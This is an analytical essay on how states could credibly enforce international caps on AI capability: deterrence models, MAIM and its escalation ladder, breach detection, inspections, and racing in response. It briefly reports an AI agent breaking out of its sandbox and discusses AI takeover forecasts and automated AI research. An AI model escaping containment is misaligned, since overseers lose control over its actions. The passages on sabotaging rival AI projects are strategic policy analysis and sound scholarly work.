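# Credible Retaliation Against Breaches of AI Capability Caps

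## AI capability caps and what makes a threat to enforce them credible

An AI capability cap is an upper limit on how capable an AI system may be, or on the activities and computing power that would take it past that limit. States could write a cap into a treaty or keep to one tacitly, each holding back because it expects the others to retaliate if it pushes ahead. Building or running AI beyond the cap is a breach. A state that breaks the cap, or is considering it, is the breacher, and a state that threatens or carries out a response is an enforcer. One government can be both. Most of the literature focuses on the United States and China, and each would be watching the other.

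A cap must specify what it limits. Compute (the chips and data centers that train and run AI, or the amount of calculation they perform) is the easiest to count, since chips and buildings are physical objects. Another option is a test score. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A cap can also prohibit an activity, usually intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without humans and each generation designs the next. The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes a worldwide halt to frontier AI until researchers have good grounds to think that progress can resume without catastrophe.

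### Why a state might break a cap, and why nobody would stop it

The incentive to breach a cap is clearest for recursion, where AI does the research that improves AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed and is copied 10,000 times. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. A state that did this while its rivals kept to the cap might reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and use it to develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them. At the extreme, the paper describes a "strategic monopoly", in which one state's advantage cancels even its rivals' nuclear deterrent.

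Fear, like ambition, can motivate a breach. A government that suspects a rival of secret work has a reason to breach first, even if it would much rather both sides stopped. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both Washington and Beijing. Even if they are right, each government would still want some assurance that the restraint is mutual.

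Inside a country, regulators, courts and eventually the police can enforce legal limits on companies. No comparable authority exists above states. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, and the United States and China each hold a veto on the UN Security Council, which could order sanctions or force. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that without the threat of force, states will renege on treaties that restrict AI. Governments keep plenty of other agreements that nobody would fight over. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI caps are different because militaries want the capabilities a cap would forbid, such as hacking, and with no good way to verify compliance, each side would assume that the other was cheating.

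### The proposals of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI labs to agree on thresholds that can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A lab could pass each threshold only after showing adequate safeguards, and where the first threshold is set should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

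Altman and Brockman say nothing about enforcement. As Constantin points out, they did not specify the level of the first limit, who would inspect the labs, or what would happen to a lab that exceeded the limit. The parties would also be companies, which leaves open what governments would do. OpenAI's recent history suggests why the lack of enforcement matters. The company says that it halted both the training and the testing of its strongest models in September, after an AI agent had broken out of its sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), and that the halt set it back against its competitors. A lab that holds back alone loses ground, and a shared limit with no penalty does little to change that if another lab quietly ignores it.

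Britain's plan is for governments. The Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, announced that the country would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The compact would have four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
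- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham described AI that improves itself without human direction as a dangerous tipping point, which comes close to naming the activity a cap would forbid. But the announcement includes no capability limit or penalty for a breach. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

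### Deterrence by denial and by punishment

If no authority will enforce a cap, the states that want it kept must rely on deterrence, threatening to punish breaches. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis, carefully examines how this might work for AI. It critiques Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the 2025 proposal that states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that seeks it. The essay's framework draws on the work of political scientist Michael Mazarr and applies to any capability cap.

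Deterrence by denial means discouraging an act by making it likely to fail, for example by arming an ally so that an invasion would go badly. Deterrence by punishment means threatening harm beyond the failure of the act, as when governments promise economic sanctions in response to military aggression. In AI, corrupting a training run so that the model is useless is denial, while shutting the breacher out of unrelated export markets is punishment. A chip embargo combines the two. Analysts often regard denial as more stable and less escalatory, at least when the defender can carry it out. However, a state with enough to gain may not be deterred if failure is only probable.

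Either kind of threat has to be credible, meaning that the other side believes it because the enforcer can carry it out and would choose to when the time came. MIRI treats these as separate requirements, capability and will, where will means resolve to respond despite the harm the enforcer would suffer as a result. The distinction is useful because an enforcer can have one without the other. A nuclear power, for example, is certainly able to destroy a rival's data center but might not be willing to.

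The threat also needs a trigger, or red line, which is the observable act that is supposed to set off a response. Together, these pieces form a checklist of seven conditions for successful deterrence.

1. Nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The enforcer can monitor the red line.
3. The enforcer can communicate the red line clearly.
4. The enforcer's ability to respond is credible.
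5. The enforcer's will to respond is credible.
6. The threatened cost exceeds the breacher's possible net gain.
7. The breacher is responsive enough to costs and benefits.

MIRI illustrates the framework with the American effort to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. A large-scale attack is both the unwanted action and the implicit red line, so the first condition is met automatically, and an invasion is hard to miss. Washington deliberately leaves its response vague, a policy called strategic ambiguity. An AI project has no equally obvious point at which it crosses a red line. MIRI thinks red lines are MAIM's biggest weakness, but MAIM's defenders disagree.

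The seventh condition requires only that the breacher weigh consequences, not that it be perfectly rational. Caution could even help the enforcer, since a government may avoid a huge investment that sabotage will probably ruin, even when the expected payoff favors going ahead. But leaders who believe their country's survival is at stake may accept risks they would normally refuse, and there is no track record for judging which effect would be stronger.

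### A two-step enforcement game

Some simple arithmetic shows how ability, will and cost fit together. The breacher moves first and either keeps the cap, which is worth 0 to it, or breaks it. If it breaks the cap, the enforcer then chooses whether to answer. An unanswered breach brings the breacher a gain of G, and an answered one a loss of C. Call p the chance of an answer, as the breacher sees it. The expected value of a breach is then

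(1 − p) × G − p × C

which is negative, so that the threat deters, whenever

p > G / (G + C).

If a breacher gains G = 100 when no one retaliates and loses C = 50 when someone does, deterrence requires the chance of retaliation to exceed 100/150, or two thirds. If the loss rises to C = 300, the chance only has to exceed one quarter. A heavy penalty can therefore deter a breach even when retaliation is quite uncertain. A larger prize raises the required chance. If the breacher values superintelligence at 10,000 and the loss is still 300, the enforcer has to seem about 97% certain to retaliate.

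p depends on both the enforcer's ability and its will to retaliate. Suppose the breacher thinks that the enforcer is 90% likely to try to retaliate, that the attempt has an even chance of working, and that a failed attempt does the breacher no harm. The chance of effective retaliation is then 45%, which is enough to deter the breach when C is 300 but not when C is 50.

The formula also sharpens an objection to MAIM from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND. A state loses its program whether it obeys the threat or defies it and is sabotaged, so C, measured against compliance, is little more than the money already spent. If C is only 5 against a G of 100, deterrence needs a response that is more than 95% certain. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that threats are useful even against a state determined to race. Such a state has to divert resources from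 research to protecting its project, and threats aimed at the riskiest methods may push it toward safer ones. That is a reasonable defense of threats as a way to slow a state down, but it doesn't show that pure denial can stop a breach altogether unless the denial is close to certain.

So far we have taken p as given. To explain where it comes from, we start after the breach and reason backward. The enforcer compares the harm it would avert by answering, H, with the loss it would incur by answering, K, which may include a risk of war. It answers only if H is greater than K. If answering would avert a harm of 80 but bring a loss of 120, a sensible government lets the breach pass, whatever it announced beforehand. The breacher can make the same comparison, so it breaks the cap. A threat is not credible unless H is greater than K, however forcefully the enforcer states it.

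If both sides knew H and K exactly, p would be either 0 or 1. It falls in between because the breacher has to guess how its rival weighs H and K. This uncertainty gives an enforcer with a weak case some room to bluff, but it also makes it hard for an enforcer with a strong case to prove it.

H also depends on time. Breakout time is the interval between the start of a breach and the point at which responses can no longer undo its advantage. As it runs out, the harm a response can still avert approaches zero, while the cost of responding probably grows because the breacher is getting stronger, so a threat that passes the test in the first month of a breach might fail it in the sixth.

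Choosing a bigger penalty creates a further problem, because the responses that hurt the breacher most, such as strikes on its territory or a full trade cutoff, also tend to hurt the enforcer most. Raising C lowers the level of belief the threat requires, but it also raises K, which makes the threat more likely to be empty. The game leaves out many things, including third countries, false alarms and the enforcer's wish to keep a reputation for later disputes (which would make retaliating more valuable). Adding them would not remove the tension between C and K, and most proposals for enforcing a cap are attempts to find a response that is painful enough to the breacher but that the enforcer would still be willing to carry out.

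### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The idea of backing an AI limit with force predates MAIM. In a 2023 article in *TIME*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on frontier AI development. If a country outside the agreement violated the limit, he wrote, the signatories should be willing to enforce the moratorium by destroying the country's "rogue datacenter by airstrike".

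MAIM reverses the order. It was proposed by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They modeled the name on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. They argue that no treaty is needed at the outset, as long as the major powers recognize the situation they are in.

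The argument begins with the claim that a rival's bid for superintelligence is dangerous either way, because the rival can dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system and puts everyone at risk, itself included, if it loses control. Other states will therefore act before the project finishes, and they have the means, because frontier AI depends on enormous data centers that nobody can currently defend against hypersonic missiles. Burying a data center would make construction take three to five times as long, raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and still leave it vulnerable to hackers and disloyal insiders. Any government tempted to seek a monopoly must then expect its rivals to wreck the attempt, so it holds back, which creates a tacit cap on AI capabilities.

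Critics dispute both main premises of MAIM. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one country could pull decisively ahead, because the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that recursion could turn a lead of months into a much larger one. MIRI accepts that the stakes are that high but doubts that sabotage would be easy, and expects attacks to delay a project rather than stop it. In the game's terms, Wildeford and Delaney question G and H, and MIRI questions p. MIRI's objection seems more damaging to MAIM, since a partial threat is less effective when the stakes are very high.

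Hendrycks and colleagues rank the possible responses on a five-rung escalation ladder, from mild and covert to violent and open.

| Rung | What the enforcer does |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spies on AI developers' workplace messages, personal devices and facilities |
| Covert sabotage | Steals model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), secretly degrades training runs, makes chips fail more often |
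| Overt sabotage | Launches cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants, deletes code |
| Kinetic attacks | Physically strikes data centers or their power plants |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks many data centers on a large scale, threatens assets unrelated to AI |

An escalation ladder gives the breacher chances to back down before things get worse. It also suits an enforcer that does not know how much force it needs, or one that has to prove its will a step at a time. Espionage, the first rung, does no damage in itself. The middle three rungs are mostly denial, and the last, threats to non-AI assets, is punishment. The ladder leaves out two other possible responses to a breach. One is cutting off trade and chips; the paper discusses chip export controls at length, but mainly as a way to keep AI from terrorists and small rogue states. The other is matching breakout, in which the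 enforcer abandons the cap too.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM is already the "default regime" among AI superpowers, because sabotage is relatively easy and the motive for it strong. They also recommend MAIM as a program for keeping the standoff from sliding into war. States should spell out their escalation ladders, build up their stock of cyberattacks so that they need not resort to missiles, and place large data centers far from cities. They should also agree not to fortify these data centers, much as the superpowers once limited missile defenses, and open them to inspection, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site complies.

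One can accept one of these and reject the other, and the description is the shakier of the two. States may well have the means and the motive to sabotage each other, but deterrence also requires would-be breachers to believe this and hold back as a result. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM slows AI only if the key decision-makers think that pressing on carries a substantial risk of sabotage or military escalation. MIRI asks why, if the regime was already in force, there were no visible threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress in 2025, apart from export controls. Covert sabotage would be hard to see, but a threat cannot deter decision-makers who have not heard it.

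How long such a standoff could last is also uncertain. Barnett and Scher point out that security at AI projects would have to keep terrorists out while still letting rival states observe and interfere. They think this is roughly compatible with frontier training that takes many thousands of advanced chips, but may not be if that requirement changes. Hendrycks and colleagues do not want the standoff to last for decades, and regard it as a way to gain time and push states toward verification.

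### Preemption, retaliation and the breached cap

MAIM borrows from MAD, but its defenders say the two work differently. MAD rests on retaliation for an attack, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja call MAIM preemption and compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program. The enforcer acts when it perceives a project as an imminent threat. In strategic writing, the more usual term for this is a preventive attack, one meant to stop a rival from gaining a future capability.

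A model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps to explain why AI enforcement cannot simply copy the nuclear pattern. In a nuclear standoff, an attacker has some chance π of destroying the other side's arsenal before it can fire back, and suffers damage D if it fails. Leaving aside the attacker's initial outlay, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds (1 − π) × D / π. With D at 1,000, the prize must exceed 1,000 if the chance of success is one in two, and 9,000 if it is one in ten. A secure second strike makes π tiny and the required prize enormous. The model has no second strike in the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly anything a human mind can), because it assumes that once the leader has such a system under control, it dominates the follower in every domain and leaves it nothing to retaliate with. That assumption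 may be too strong, but if it is even partly right, the response has to come before the project is complete.

Preemption has an advantage over nuclear retaliation in will, because a government still gains something by disabling an unfinished AI project. Firing back after a nuclear attack can't bring back the dead, so H is close to zero when the government must act, and strategists have long worried about whether a threat to retaliate is believable.

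The response to a breached cap can be both preemption and retaliation. If two states have agreed not to run an intelligence recursion and one of them starts, the other might knock out the power supply of the data centers involved a month later. This strike would retaliate for the violation of a known limit and also prevent a superintelligence that does not yet exist. The agreement probably helps the enforcer justify itself to allies and to its own public, since it can point to a broken promise, while a purely preventive attacker can point only to its fears. Once breakout time has run out, a strike can no longer prevent the superintelligence and can only punish a state that may by then be too powerful to punish.

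The mixture also matters for secrecy. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because a developer who expects sabotage will be wary no matter who is behind it. That is plausible for denial, but enforcing a cap also requires the breacher to connect the damage with the breach. If it blames faulty chips for its ruined training run, it will replace them and start again.

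## Recognizing a breach in time to respond

An enforcer that wants to stop a breach, and not just punish it, must finish its response while stopping the project still helps. It first has to collect signs that something is wrong and judge what they mean. Then it has to convince its own leaders, and usually its allies, before it can act. Even a successful action may take a while to have an effect, since a country that can't buy new chips still has its old ones. The threat can only work if

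signs + judgment + persuasion + action + effect < breakout time.

If an enforcer spends 4 weeks collecting signs of a breach, 11 judging them, 3 persuading people and 1 acting, and the damage takes another week to show, the whole process takes 20 weeks. Only the 11-week figure comes from a real case, discussed below. Preparation can shorten some of these steps. Allies can agree on their response in advance, and Hendrycks and Khoja note that preparing attacks on rivals' data centers is part of a military cyber command's ordinary job. Judgment is harder to speed up because it depends on evidence that doesn't exist until the breach begins.

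Delay also matters more when AI speeds up research. In 20 weeks, a project running at twice the normal pace makes 40 weeks of progress, and one running at ten times the normal pace makes nearly four years' worth.

### How long is breakout time?

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, most projections show an intelligence recursion taking months to years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals plenty of time to disrupt it. They read David Abecassis of MIRI as worried that it could take only days to weeks. He gives no figure in his essay, and says only that others find it plausible that a recursion could move too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. MIRI also objects that the deployment of automated researchers is the last possible moment to react, so a red line there leaves little room for mistakes even if a recursion takes months.

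A simple model in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, helps show what each side has to assume. It supposes that researchers' labor and the computing power for their experiments matter about equally for improving AI software. If computing power stays fixed, the pace of progress grows with the square root of labor, so going ten times as fast takes a hundred times as much labor. If superintelligence is five years of normal progress away, a breacher going ten times as fast reaches it in six months. Reaching it in two weeks would require going 130 times as fast, with about 17,000 times as much labor. AI systems might supply that labor, since they are easy to copy, but Cotra notes that new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

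Months therefore seem a better guess than weeks for a project that starts five years from its goal. A project that starts one year from its goal would need about five weeks at the tenfold pace, much less than the 20-week response above. So the dispute is partly about how advanced AI is when the recursion begins.

The news from 2026 favors the critics on that point. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation of recent progress leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Both forecasts start from November 2026, with humans still directing the research, so neither is an estimate of breakout time. But if they are even roughly right, a recursion that begins in 2027 may start close to superintelligence.

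Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if a recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line, states could agree on earlier red lines with wider safety margins. MIRI would move the line back as far as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, even though this would delay some of AI's benefits. An earlier red line gives outsiders more time to respond, but only if they can see when a rival crosses it.

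### What outsiders could see in 2026

The 11 weeks in the example is how long METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent estimating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks.

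METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, even though Anthropic was cooperating. The public could not check METR's judgment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. An enforcer studying a foreign project would probably see much less than METR did, and the project might be trying to fool it.

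Watching a rival's products would not have been enough to detect the acceleration in AI progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) explains that someone looking only at public models could argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Recognition also came late. On November 5, METR judged it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the models Anthropic had sixteen weeks earlier, on July 15, had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

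Intelligence agencies have other ways to gather evidence, and Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most labs as remarkably lax. An enforcer might also have an easier question to answer than METR did, because it may not need to measure the speed of research if stolen messages reveal that humans have stopped directing it. But showing stolen messages to allies can expose the spy or the hacked network, so an enforcer that saves time reaching a judgment may lose some of it persuading them.

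Physical signs are easier to share, but they may be weaker evidence than many proposals for a cap assume. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that in December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN called this bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the claim covers only most models, so the largest ones may well have used more. Still, Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, warned that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ could miss some capable models. The company has recommended 10²⁵ since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

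That difference matters a lot to anyone trying to spot a training run from outside. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy 29,000 chips for 100 days, while a run of 10²⁵ would occupy 2,900. A recursion would probably be much bigger than a single run, because thousands of AIs doing research would need chips to run on and more for their experiments. But companies also build huge data centers to serve customers, and a satellite image can't show what the chips are being used for.

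A test score would be closer to what a cap is meant to limit. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for comparing developers by perplexity or, equivalently, by its logarithm, loss. A lower loss means better predictions. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems once their loss had fallen to about 0.76.

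Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answers that this measure covers only the first stage of training and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but The Rupture Brief reports that they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Each lab also tests on its own private code, so the labs' figures aren't comparable. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much progress a perplexity cap would miss. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights, capability at a fixed perplexity still rose about 52% as fast as it did for the best models of that kind. If the same is true of the leading labs, which Ivanov stresses is uncertain, a state could obey the cap and still improve its models about half as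 fast as it would without one.

### False alarms and the will to respond

With evidence this ambiguous, an enforcer will sometimes suspect a project that is keeping the cap. Suppose that 5% of suspect projects really are breaches, and that monitoring flags 80% of breaches and 10% of innocent projects. Out of 1,000 suspect projects, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
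| Breaches | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Innocent projects | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flagged projects, about 30%, are breaches. Most of the alarms are false even though the monitoring is fairly accurate, because innocent projects far outnumber breaches.

Uncertainty about whether a breach has occurred weakens the will to respond. In the two-step game, if the harm averted, H, is 200 and the enforcer's own loss from responding, K, is 120, the enforcer would respond if it were sure of a breach. If there is only a 30% chance that the project is a breach, the expected harm averted falls to about 60, and the enforcer does better to wait. It would need to be at least 60% sure. A milder response with a K of 40 would be worthwhile even at 30%, which is a good argument for starting low on the escalation ladder.

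The enforcer could also run a second test. If it is independent of the first and equally accurate, a project that fails both is in breach about 77% of the time. But the second test takes time, and requiring a project to fail both catches only 32 of the 50 breaches, compared with 40 for the first test alone. Independence may also be hard to achieve, since two agencies that read the same satellite images are likely to make the same mistakes.

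The 5% matters as much as the accuracy of the monitoring. Only a few countries and companies can build frontier AI, so the figure would be a government's guess about its rival rather than a measured rate. If the government thinks that half of all suspect projects are breaches, it would be 89% sure of a breach after the same flag. After a cap has worked for years, leaders may therefore find it hard to enforce because they have come to expect compliance. A deeply suspicious government may attack on thin evidence.

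Rehman and colleagues at RAND have warned that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja agree, but say the danger comes from any race to superintelligence, not from MAIM in particular. They seem right about a race, but under a cap, mistaken attacks also weaken deterrence, because a government that expects to be attacked even if it complies has less to lose by breaking the cap.

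### Creeping violations

A careful breacher would try to exceed the cap gradually, not in the single event we have assumed so far. MIRI compares this problem in AI to the "salami slicing" in disputes over Ukraine and Taiwan, in which an aggressor advances in steps so small that none clearly justifies a response.

AI research may move this way even if nobody intends it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, and that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. If each new tool makes research 10% faster, 25 tools make it almost 11 times as fast, and nobody could say which tool broke the cap. A red line at fully autonomous research also leaves a loophole, because a breacher could keep a few people to approve what the machines propose.

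Broader red lines have their own problems. MIRI explains that developers who build a model to be good at programming will probably also make it better at AI research, whether or not they intend to. Further training and better software around a model can also make it more capable after it has passed its tests.

Anthropic's statements in 2026 show how hard it can be to date a crossing. Its threshold for dramatic acceleration is progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, with the doubling plausibly due to AI. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic called a factor above 2 plausible in the private version, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In early November Anthropic wrote in a securities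 filing that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought it already had. On November 10 Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed. A government seems unlikely to risk war over a difference as small as that between 1.97 and 2.

A far-sighted enforcer would count the harm from all future steps, which could easily justify an early response. But it would have to persuade its allies to punish the breacher for steps it hasn't taken yet. By the time the pattern is undeniable, most of the breakout time may be gone.

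### Do vague red lines deter?

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't require precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, but no rival has taken down the US power grid. Laws also use deliberately loose words such as "reasonable" and still constrain behavior. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that "AGI" means too little to serve as a threshold, and want governments to make their positions clearer through continuing talks.

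Some arithmetic suggests that they are partly right. Suppose the path to a full recursion has ten steps, and the breacher gains 10 from each step but loses 50 if the enforcer responds. By the formula for the two-step game, a step stops being worthwhile once the chance of a response exceeds 10/60, or about 17%. Suppose also that the breacher is certain the enforcer will respond at one of the ten steps, but thinks each equally likely. The chance of a response is 1 in 10 at the first step, 1 in 9 at the second if the first went unanswered, and rises to 1 in 6 by the fifth. At that point the breacher no longer expects to gain by continuing, so a cautious one stops after four steps. If the enforcer had instead set a precise red line at the eighth step, the breacher could have taken seven.

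The result changes if the breacher suspects a bluff. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the enforcer will never respond, it sees only a 5% chance of a response at the first step. Each unanswered step makes a bluff look more likely, so that chance rises only to 9% by the tenth step, and the breacher completes the breach. In this model, an enforcer can be vague about where its red line is as long as the breacher is sure that it has one.

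The model also assumes that the enforcer sees every step, and here the comparison with the power grid fails. Everyone would notice a national blackout, so the only uncertainty is how bad an attack has to be to trigger retaliation. With AI, the enforcer may not know what its rival has done. The legal comparison has a similar weakness, because courts decide what "reasonable" means case by case, and no court does that for rival states. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that when talks fail, the enforcer can escalate early to signal that its rival has crossed a line. That could work, but the rival needs time to understand the signal and back down, which also uses up some of the breakout time.

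### Inspections and the lesson of 1963

Inspections would help with nearly all of these problems, but a state has to be persuaded to let inspectors in. The MAIM proposal relies on the threat of sabotage, because a government that fears an attack has a reason to open its data centers. MIRI objects that this is circular, since the enforcer needs inspections to know whether a rival has crossed the red line, but needs a credible threat to enforce that line to get the inspections. MIRI says the enforcer could avoid this by threatening assets that have no clear link to dangerous AI, but calls this unprecedented and expects states to resist it as blackmail.

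A less drastic option may be to rely on spies and satellites, which already provide some information, and to treat a refused inspection as the red line. Refusals are easy to observe, but they are only weak evidence of a breach. If 90% of breachers and half of innocent states would refuse an inspection, a refusal raises the chance of a breach from 5% to only about 9%. Innocent states have good reasons to refuse, as the history of nuclear testing shows.

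In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year while Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could live with, not technical calculations. Inspections were also an opportunity to spy.

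If one of 20 ambiguous tremors in a year were a bomb, inspectors who chose sites at random would find it 15% of the time with three visits and still only 35% of the time with seven. If detection always led to a penalty, that penalty would have to be nearly six times the gain from cheating to deter the test with three visits, and about twice the gain with seven.

The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the one kind that required intrusive inspections. An AI cap could likewise limit large, visible data centers but leave out research methods that outsiders can't see. Daley, drawing on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, explains that the access that reassures a rival can also reveal weaknesses the rival could exploit in a later war. He also expects a state hoping for a decisive lead in AI to have little interest in being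 monitored.

Slow detection was less of a problem for the negotiators of the 1963 nuclear test ban, because one hidden test would hardly have changed the nuclear balance, and inspectors who missed it could look again after the next tremor. Under an AI capability cap, an inspector who reaches a data center after the breakout time has passed can confirm the breach, but the enforcer can no longer undo it.

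## Answering a breach by abandoning the cap too

An enforcer can respond to a breach with matching breakout, in which it also abandons the cap and starts building what the breacher is building. This requires no missiles or hackers and would be hard to call an act of war. The breacher keeps what it has built so far but loses the main benefit of the cap, its rival's restraint.

The idea is as old as nuclear arms control. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, listed the consequences that might deter a violator, from bad publicity to military measures. Some of these only restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement. Matching breakout does this, so it can only deter a state that prefers the cap to an open race.

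### How long the race has to last

Suppose a breacher gains 2 a month while it races alone. After m months the enforcer matches it, and from then on the breacher is worse off than it would have been if both had kept the cap, because it now has to pay for a race and live with the dangers of its rival's AI. Call that loss 2 a month, and suppose the race lasts n months. Leaving aside any preference for early gains over later ones, the breach is worth

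2m − 2n

which is negative only if n exceeds m. A breach that goes unanswered for six months brings in 12, so the race that follows has to last more than six months to cancel the gain. If the two sides patch up the cap after four months, the breacher comes out 4 ahead.

The enforcer therefore wants m to be small, but m includes the time it takes to recognize the breach. The 20-week response in the earlier example already takes almost five months, and matching adds the time needed to train a comparable model. If the breacher gains a decisive lead before then, it never suffers the losses, and no value of n will deter it.

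### Fear of the technology and the temptation to renegotiate

The threat to abandon the cap too is credible only if the enforcer would rather race than stay capped while its rival races. If staying capped is worth 0 to the enforcer and racing is worth 1, it will race, and the breacher should expect it to. But if racing also carries an expected loss of 2 from accidents or loss of control over the enforcer's own AI, racing is worth −1. It then does better to stay capped, so the threat isn't credible.

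This is a problem for a cap on AI because governments can accept one for two different reasons. A government that mainly fears losing the race has strong reason to respond to a breach by racing too, but one that fears the technology itself has to threaten to do what it thinks might end in catastrophe. The more convincingly its leaders have explained why nobody should build superintelligence, the harder it is to believe that they would build it in response to a breach.

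The threat's credibility therefore depends on how much danger a second racer adds. *Against racing to AGI* gives reasons to think it adds more than a little, even though the breacher has already put everyone at risk. Racing means trading some safety for speed, and several of the risks the paper describes, including a takeover by misaligned AI, could arise at many stages of development, even long after the first AGI. On that view, a second hurried project adds another chance for something to go wrong. If the added loss were 0.5 instead of 2, though, matching would still be worth 0.5 and the threat would be credible.

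Even an enforcer that starts to match may not keep it up. Suppose that in the six-month breach example, the enforcer plans to race for seven months, which also leaves it 2 a month worse off than a working cap would. After one month, the breacher offers to restore the cap. Accepting spares the enforcer six more months of racing, a loss of 12, so it is tempted to agree. The breacher then keeps a net gain of 12 − 2 = 10. If it foresees this deal, the threat of a seven-month race won't deter it much.

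The enforcer could refuse to restore the cap until it has caught up, or until the breacher has deleted the models it built during the breach. Either condition would take away some of the breacher's gain. But deletion is hard to verify because a copy of a model is easy to hide, and researchers would still remember what they learned.

### RAND's model of the choice to accelerate

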